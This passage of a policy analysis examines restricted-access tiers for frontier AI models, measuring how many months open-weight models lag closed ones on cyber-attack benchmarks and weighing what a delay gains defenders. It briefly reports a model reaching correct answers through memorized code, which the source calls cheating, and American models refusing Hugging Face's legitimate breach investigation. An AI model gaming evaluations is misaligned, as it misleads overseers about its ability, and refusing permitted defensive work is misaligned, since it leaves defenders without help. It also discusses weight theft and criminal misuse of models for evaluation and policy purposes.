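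The skill a user needs depends on how much of the work the model leaves to them. The AI Security Institute judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but only when someone directed it to do so and had already given it access. Someone who cannot get that access gains much less from downloading the model. Anthropic's misuse cases suggest that users now need less skill. In these cases, individual criminals and a political activist used Claude to run campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. These people used a hosted model, but an open-weight model of similar ability would presumably help them as much. In biology, the user must also do laboratory work that a downloaded model cannot do.

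### Theft of weights

Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into a developer's systems and steal a model's weights. The thief would need a way into a well-guarded network, or an accomplice inside it, and enough hardware to run the model. The thief would not have to pay for training, and the stolen model, unlike a distilled copy, would have all the abilities of the original.

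The accusations of 2026 concern answers harvested from models and are not evidence that anyone stole a frontier model's weights. Press reports also described unauthorized use of Mythos. This differs from stealing weights because someone with a stolen login can use a model without possessing it, and the developer can cut off that person's access.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model, so anyone who stole the weights behind the public version would also get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organizations. The stolen weights would not include filters that run separately from the model.

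A developer can make theft harder by limiting how many employees can reach the weights and how much data can leave the machines that store them. These precautions have to be in place before the public release, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training begins to produce a useful model. The 30-day government review in the United States increases the risk of theft if it gives more people access to the model.

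## How long restricted models stay ahead

Most people outside the tier go without a restricted model's capability until an open-weight model matches it, and the lag measures how long that takes. For cyber capabilities in 2026, most of the lags testers reported were between four and eight months. The lags differ as much because of the tests and dates chosen as because of how fast the open-weight models caught up.

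### How to calculate a lag

A tester gives the same tasks to an open-weight model and to a series of older closed models, finds the earliest closed model that did equally well, and subtracts its release date from the open model's. If the open model scores s and came out on the date t_open, then

lag = t_open − t_closed(s),

where t_closed(s) is the date of the first closed model to score s or better. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If the first closed model to do as well came out in February, the lag is four months.

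This shows how long only closed models had the abilities of February's best model, but it can't show how long June's best closed model will stay ahead.

A lag is also a distance in time, which is different from a distance in ability. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If d is the doubling time and L the lag, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open ones can. With a lag of four months, that is

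2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8.

If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at four, the ratio would rise to about 2.5. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the lag stays the same.

### The British and American measurements

The most detailed public measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026. It tests models on 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or breaking weak cryptography, and on attacks against simulated networks. The narrow tasks span four levels of difficulty, and each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The simulated attacks include "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

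The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. It combines results from several benchmarks into one score, similar to a chess rating. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber and overall abilities with those of earlier American models.

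| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | British narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | British narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None, as it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
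| GLM-5.2 | American cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American overall score | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

AISI summarizes its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The upper figure of 7 months slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on "The Last Ones", because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was itself behind the best closed models of its time.

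The narrowing is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The new range comes from two models and overlaps slightly with the old one. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls partway through one, the tester can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" until step 11 and then stalled. Still, two government institutes using different test sets both found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on their broad cyber measures, which makes that number more reliable than either result alone.

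The lag was two months longer in overall ability than in cyber ability. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI has never published the test, so no developer could have trained on its answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give K3's lag in months, partly because the two institutes could estimate its overall cyber ability from only one benchmark. On average, K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but behind the strongest American models at step 28.5.

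The published scores suggest that K3 lagged closed models by at least roughly three months. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GPT-5.5, a model from April, had scored 40.7% in CAISI's earlier report, so closed models had passed K3's level by April at the latest. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Small differences on this test mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one of the institutes' reports and 24% in the other, but the difference between K3 and GPT-5.5 is about three times as large.

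### How the choice of test changes the lag

The lag does not show up on a test that is too easy. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from a Stanford competition and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. Both models got nearly every problem right, so these scores are not good evidence that GLM-5.2 had overtaken Mythos Preview at mathematics.

Some cyber tests have the same defect. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Z.ai's figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench they scored 54.4% and 78.0%. The lag measured on CyberGym would therefore be zero, even though GLM-5.3 has yet to catch up on ExploitBench. CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*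 (2026) describes it as essentially saturated, partly because the instructions don't make clear that only crashes caused by the described flaw count. Even a very capable model can lose points by triggering a different crash, so a score below 100% may already be close to the maximum.

The lag also depends on which skill is being tested. GLM-5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos Preview, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that it was already in roughly the same range at detecting flaws. But CAISI gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI offers a likely explanation. Mythos Preview may never have been far ahead at finding flaws, so GLM-5.2 may have had little ground to make up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently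 found most of curl's flaws already.

Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 roughly level with American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but behind on several tests from the suite CAISI had chosen in advance.

Memorized code is a less obvious distortion. The security research firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized during training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorization distorts individual scores more than it distorts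 comparisons between models.

Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. The firm had seen a similar progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right match, GLM-5.3 lagged by about eight months on these attacks, twice CAISI's estimate for the same model.

### How the tester's effort changes the lag

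Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. If testers do more of it for one model than for another, the measured lag between them changes. Even a change of prompt can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the lag did not change.

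A better harness, the software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work, might matter more. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) claims that small open models in sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models. Its main example is the Czech company Aisle, which it credits with reproducing Mythos's flaw-finding results on a cheaper model. Epoch AI describes Aisle's claim more narrowly, as small models recognizing several flaws that Anthropic had already publicized, which is much easier than discovering them.

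Harnesses had helped less with exploit development by the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview gained full control of the target on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. According to Anthropic, only one other model gained full control on any of them, and it did so on two, using a proprietary harness that it needed. The argument about harnesses therefore seems strongest for the skill in which Mythos had the smallest lead.

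Another way to equalize effort is to spend the same amount of money on each model. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run V4-Pro 71 times. At equal cost, the lag would be shorter than AISI's on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but no shorter on the later steps of a network attack if V4-Pro never reaches them.

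The comparison also depends on whether the closed models' safeguards are on. CAISI turned off their outer safeguards when it measured capability, which is the right comparison for a tier because it shows what an approved user can do that others can't. For an unapproved user who wants an exploit, however, a weaker model such as GLM-5.2, which never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, may be more useful than a stronger one that declines.

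### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is the clearest test of how long a restriction holds, because Anthropic kept the model from the public and an open-weight model then came close to matching it. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

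Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. This in effect created a small access tier. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

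Only one of the safeguards Z.ai had added, the training to refuse malicious tasks, would stay with a downloaded copy of the model. The weights were due for release on 28 August, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026).

The length of the lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Glasswing members received Mythos Preview on 7 April, 143 days before 28 August and 129 days before Z.ai's announcement. Anthropic had an early version before April, so counting from the model's internal completion would give the longest lag, but the public can't calculate it without knowing when Anthropic considered the model finished.

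Mythos Preview never went on general sale. The nearest equivalent is Claude Fable 5, the public version of its successor, which came out on 9 June, 80 days before the GLM-5.3 weights were due. But Fable's safeguards blocked most of the relevant work, so its release date is a poor guide to when the public could use the capability. The April date is the best one for judging the tier, because approved defenders then gained a capability that others lacked.

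### Why near parity still means a lag of four months

Anthropic later ran both models on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56 of 410, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is

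√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.122 × 0.878 + 0.137 × 0.863)/410] ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from GLM-5.3 being about 3 points better to Mythos being about 6 points better. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably are not. With 41 flaws in the benchmark, 410 attempts would mean ten per flaw, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can often do it again. The test is also good evidence only about flaws in one part of one browser. In a separate Anthropic test, where a model has to take over the sequence of instructions a program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

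A near match makes Mythos look less special, but it also strengthens the case for restricting the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's products. Tom's Hardware raises the second effect as a possible motive, though only as speculation. The result is easier to believe because CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos at automating exploits, and because Z.ai's self-reported ExploitBench score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

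CAISI nevertheless estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. The two findings are consistent, since an open-weight model that matches in late August what a closed model could do in early April lags by four to five months. By late August, American developers had moved on to models such as Mythos 5, which scored more than 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures.

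GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview on one difficult part of an attack, but probably not on carrying out an attack from start to finish. On Irregular's multistage scenarios, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 succeeded in only three of 13 scenarios, so its overall rate could have been at most about 23%. This comparison assumes that the scenarios were the same and that each had an equal number of runs.

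Open-weight models approached Mythos Preview on exploits sooner than earlier trends implied. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). On that trend, closed models would have reached the same level around November 2026, and open-weight models, if they took another 4 to 7 months, between March and June 2027. Even the low end of Epoch's interval and the shortest lag would have put the date at November 2026, but GLM-5.3 came close on exploits in August.

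One case can't establish a new rate, and Epoch's index covers far more than the exploit tests on which GLM-5.3 did so well. But the case does show that a large jump at the frontier doesn't necessarily produce a proportionately long lead, and that a lag can end abruptly. In late July, K3 could not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. A month later, a model that could do so was due to have its weights released.

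### Tests from November 2026

The testing company Vals compared restricted and open-weight models on two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on reporting by Wired. In one scenario the models had to get into a corporate network through its public website. In the other they had to break into one company and use it to reach another. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only through the Daybreak programme achieved about 81% of the goals, and DeepSeek achieved 73%.

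The two models differed more clearly in the harder scenario, where GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek achieved 21. This agrees with the earlier evidence that open-weight models are furthest behind on long attacks, although chance could explain part of the six-goal difference. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

Converting these results into a lead in months would require scores from older closed models on the same networks. OpenAI also offered a stronger security model than GPT-6 Sol, called GPT-6 Cyber. Vals measured how much an approved customer gained from one restricted model, and that gain may have been very small on the easier network.

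Open-weight models came out ahead in another November test. The security company A Security gave seven models the same 100 leads to possible flaws in web applications. It had built the applications for the test, so no model could have memorized them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed 93% of the real flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 confirmed 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. None of the five closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did better than GLM-5.3 on average.

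DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also never succeeded in Anthropic's test of taking over a program. This can be consistent with its web application result, because following up a lead in a web application is much easier than defeating a modern browser's defences. There may no longer be a measurable lag on the easier task, and a tier that restricts it no longer withholds much from anyone.

### Why the cyber lag may not hold for biology

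AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities, and neither institute has published a comparable estimate of the lag for help with biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in greater detail, than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is some evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but almost none about its ability.

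General science tests are the nearest substitute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On FrontierScience, which uses harder olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. Open-weight models may therefore be close behind in textbook knowledge. Neither test covers the practical skill of growing a pathogen in a laboratory.

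The lag in biology could well be longer than in cyber. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments, where a computer can check within seconds or minutes whether an attack worked. A developer who wanted to train a model in laboratory work the same way would need a laboratory and would often have to wait days for an experiment. However, if the dangerous part of a model's help is mainly written knowledge, the lag could be as short as in cyber or shorter. A government that applied the four-month figure from cyber to a biology tier would therefore be guessing.

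## What a delay gains and what it costs

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to fix their software first. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. On this argument, a tier that lasts only a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders get enough done in that time to outweigh the restriction's drawbacks.

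### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can follow the most advanced models by watching the few developers who can afford the largest training runs. To stop terrorists from hacking a power grid, though, a government has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. It would eventually have to police ordinary computers. Toner thinks such a regime would become more invasive and less effective as it grew.

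She therefore opposes restricting these abilities indefinitely but supports delaying their spread, one of two ways she gives to lengthen the buffer. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices. Six more months of warning would lengthen the buffer as much as six more months of restriction, without denying anyone access.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 shows this worry is realistic.

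*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its files. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files (defence). It can also limit the damage from a theft by storing misleading documents among the real ones (remedy). These measures work whichever model the criminal used, so they remain useful after an access tier has eroded.

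### How much defenders can fix in time

A simple model shows how the value of a delay depends on the speed of repair. Suppose attackers get the restricted capability after L months, and defenders fix half of the remaining exposed flaws every h months. The share of flaws still open when the attackers catch up is

2^(−L/h).

A flaw counts as fixed here only once users have installed the patch. The middle column below gives the result for a lag of exactly five months.

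| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after exactly 5 months | Still open if the lag averages 5 months but could end at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 22% |
| 5 months | 50% | 59% |
| 12 months | 75% | 78% |

The last column uses a formula from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which treats the arrival of a substitute as a random event. If defenders complete fixes at a rate μ and adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate λ, the chance that a given fix comes first is μ/(μ + λ). Here μ is ln 2/h and λ is one-fifth per month. Uncertainty about when the substitute will arrive hurts fast defenders most, because they lose mainly when it arrives unusually early.

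If the developer also plans to release the model publicly after a time τ, the chance becomes

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection, and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and extending it forever would raise that only to 11.1%. Keeping a tier in place longer therefore does very little for slow defenders whose adversaries can get the capability elsewhere.

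Both versions leave out newly exposed flaws. Suppose a bank starts with 1,000 unfixed flaws, fixes half every five months, and gains 100 new ones each month. After five months it has about 860, not 500, and at that pace it will never get below about 720. Microsoft's monthly release for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, plus another 427 in Chromium, the software its Edge browser is built on (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Every company that uses these products had to install the fixes, whoever had found the flaws.

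Averages also hide how exposed defenders outside a tier remain. If members fix half their flaws every month and everyone else takes a year to fix half, after five months members have 3% left and the others have 75%, so an attacker can target the others. Even the members may not be safe, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company began with 20 flaws and each independently has a 3% chance of still being open, there is nearly an even chance that at least one is.

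A repair can also fail to stop an attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well AI models attack and repair software in five non-public environments. The models scored better at repair than at attack in two environments and worse in three. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. The intervals were not independent, so 18% is not a general failure rate, but the result suggests that counting patches overstates protection.

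### What the head start has fixed

Glasswing's early results were impressive where a company controlled its own code. In May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of release timing, cites this case to argue that defenders should get a model first. If both sides get it at once, attackers keep their usual advantage of needing less time to act.

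Patching open-source software has gone much more slowly, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows progress as of 2 November.

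| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If the reports were a month old on average, that would mean fixing half the remaining flaws every five months, and if they were three months old, every 16 months. The true pace could be faster, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and some will be wrong. It could also be slower, since Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches. Either way, open-source repair looks closer to the lower rows of the earlier table than to the top one. Anthropic had also not yet reported most of the candidates to anyone, and an attacker with a comparable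 model could find many of the same flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. (The dashboard's 629 is a separate count, and outsiders cannot easily explain the gap.) VulnCheck also linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. It takes this low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful head start would also produce a low number, because flaws that defenders find and fix first should not turn up in attacks.

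VulnCheck's complaint about workload is stronger. Anthropic admitted in October that it was "bottlenecked" by a shortage of people to validate its findings, and it launched a scanner that leaves maintainers to check the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The maintainer of curl, the data-transfer program, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Curl had already been checked unusually thoroughly, so reports on other projects may be accurate more often.

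One of Anthropic's own figures raises doubts about how much the restricted model mattered. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The shortage of people to make repairs slowed defenders more than the lack of a better model did. A restricted model eases that shortage only if it also writes and tests the fixes.

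OpenAI's results are easier to judge from individual cases than from totals. Its best-known contribution, apart from the browser and kernel flaws it announced with Daybreak, is finding two flaws in PHP, a programming language that some 70% of websites reportedly use. The PHP flaws became the centre of what people called Black October.

### Black October

The name spread online after a series of serious incidents in the second half of October 2026. The security company Hacktron counts five that became public between the 16th and the 23rd. The following details come from its *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

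| Incident | Fix or containment | Exploitation known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts; 24 firewalls taken over |
| Flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | Listed by the US government as exploited, with few details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Early August | Cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| Maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers | 21 October | No public reports |
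| Compromised keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | 17 October | No malicious use confirmed |

Plex had released its fix more than two months before the incident made news, which shows how long a flaw can stay useful to attackers after the vendor patches it.

The company Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's models, and Google's security firm Wiz found them with its own, according to Sundararajan in *Black October*. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Defenders therefore appear to have had a head start on very serious flaws, but they lost much of it when details leaked before the patch was ready. Volunteers were doing much of the patching, and the first patches did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws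 in the ten hours before the announcement and millions later, its chief executive told the Hindustan Times in *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*.

There is less evidence that AI carried out the attacks. The researchers who uncovered the takeover of the 24 firewalls found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hindustan Times reported that hackers had used AI agents against 16 Korean banks and investment companies, and that Microsoft had accused a Chinese group of automating its attacks with AI. Without knowing which models these groups used, nobody can say whether an access tier failed to stop them or was irrelevant. Attempted attacks are also far more common than successful ones, and Wiz had not seen one complete compromise in its own monitoring. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*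 notes that a rise in published flaws does not by itself mean a rise in successful attacks.

One experiment suggests that better models still gave an attacker an advantage. A PHP2Shell exploit built for one server rarely works on another, because their memory layouts differ. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tried never succeeded. Delaying attackers' access to models that can do this would have given website owners more time to install the patch, although Hacktron expects the gap between frontier and open-weight models to narrow.

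### An open-weight Mythos in April

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. He still expected people to muddle through, but he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software.

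His original argument has a gap. GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months after Glasswing members got Mythos Preview, and by then Mozilla and others had fixed many of the flaws that a leak in April would have exposed. A quiet September could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked. September was also a short test, because attacks can take months to come to light. In October, for example, people discussed a compromise of the backup company AOMEI's update servers that had lasted from April to July.

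The delay did not remove the danger, even from Firefox. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which is one reason Lambert thinks an exploit alone is a poor guide to the eventual harm.

### The harm a model adds

A tier loses much of its justification once people can get the same ability elsewhere. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that access to a model adds compared with the tools people already have. Commey draws on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, who argued that the risk of an open model should be measured against its substitutes, and turns part of the idea into a formula. If a model gives someone a useful capability q, and that person would otherwise find substitutes at a rate λ, releasing the model now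 adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

to what the person can do at time t. If a substitute takes five months on average, release adds 37% of q when measured five months later and 9% when measured after a year.

The rate differs between people. An intelligence agency can distil or steal a model, so restricting a single company's model may delay the agency very little. An opportunistic criminal and a small hospital that wants to check its own systems can do neither, so both gain almost the full value of q from a release. Commey shows that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders in time spent with the capability exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In one of his examples, defenders instead find substitutes much faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary's capability as to the defenders'.

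This still doesn't settle which policy is best, because release also helps opportunists and nobody can undo it. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Immediate open release with default safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31%, and permanent controlled access in 18%. Widening the ranges of assumed values raised the share for controlled access to 32%, so these percentages mostly reflect the inputs and can't be read as odds for a real decision.

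Once an equally good open-weight model is available, the original poses almost no marginal risk in the hands of anyone who can run the substitute. The marginal risk falls at different times for different tasks. After GLM-5.3, it was probably close to zero for a tool that finds flaws in web applications, but not for a model that can adapt a difficult exploit in hours.

Marginal risk is a better guide to lifting a restriction than to making the first open release. If every developer compares its new model with the most capable one already available, each release can seem to add little risk even though together they add a great deal. A slightly better model can also still be dangerous even if another dangerous model has already been released.

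### Who pays for the delay

A delay harms defenders most directly. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, needed help with a breach of its systems, its requests to American models were refused, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Working out how an attack happened involves much of the same material as planning one, so a cautious safeguard can block both. A firm that can switch to an open-weight model loses some quality and time, but one without the staff or computers to run it may get no help while it is under attack.

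Sharing results reduces this disadvantage, but it does little for a company whose flaws are in software it wrote itself. Quartz (2026) reported that, from May, Anthropic let Glasswing members share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

Members of a programme also gain an advantage over their competitors. A security firm with a restricted model can sell work that its rivals can't do, and a bank can find its weaknesses earlier. RUSI sees a similar effect among developers, since one that gives the US government early access may be better placed to win public contracts. These advantages give people inside a tier a reason to want the tier to last, even after it has stopped protecting anyone.

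Foreign governments have another reason to resent a tier because they may lose access overnight, as they did in June. RUSI expects this to strengthen their efforts to build or adopt alternatives. In Britain, a coalition that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission proposed measures on technological sovereignty, including European AI tools. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

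Some of these projects began before the restrictions. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model, in February, before either Glasswing or the June directive. Few of the projects are likely to match the American frontier soon, but they can weaken a tier without matching it. A government that finances a model slightly behind the frontier, or moves its public services to a Chinese model, adds to the demand for outside supply and may shorten the delay that the restriction was meant to create.

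### Whether biological defences could keep up

The case for a short delay depends on software that people can repair in weeks. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch and doesn't claim to be an expert in the field. Few of them could be finished in five months. If it took three years to put half of the needed protection in place, the patching model would leave 91% of the work undone after a five-month lag.

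The delays come from physical work. A software company can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost, but somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Even with an enormous emergency effort in 2020, the first Western authorization of a fully trialled coronavirus vaccine came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and scientists could already study that pathogen. DNA screening could probably move fastest, because a supplier can add a check to its ordering system, but a buyer can evade it by using a supplier that doesn't screen.

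Biological defenders have more time than the lag alone would give them, for two reasons. Someone with a dangerous model still has to do the laboratory work, so an attack would not follow as soon as the model became available. Defenders can also start preparing before any model is fully capable. Toner thought the buffer period for known pathogens had already begun, citing the safety report for OpenAI's research tool Deep Research, in which OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

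When defences are slow to build, each month of delay achieves less, but a mistaken release also does much more harm, because nobody can quickly protect a whole population after an outbreak begins. A biology tier may therefore have to last for years to give defenders useful time to prepare, which would be hard if open-weight models catch up as quickly as they have in cybersecurity.

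## Computers and encryption: export limits overtaken by the market

The United States limited exports of fast computers and strong encryption decades before anyone proposed tiers for AI models. It based the limits on calculating speed for computers and key length for encryption. These limits repeatedly fell behind the market, and because the numbers were public, exporters and critics could see when that happened.

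### How the computer limits worked

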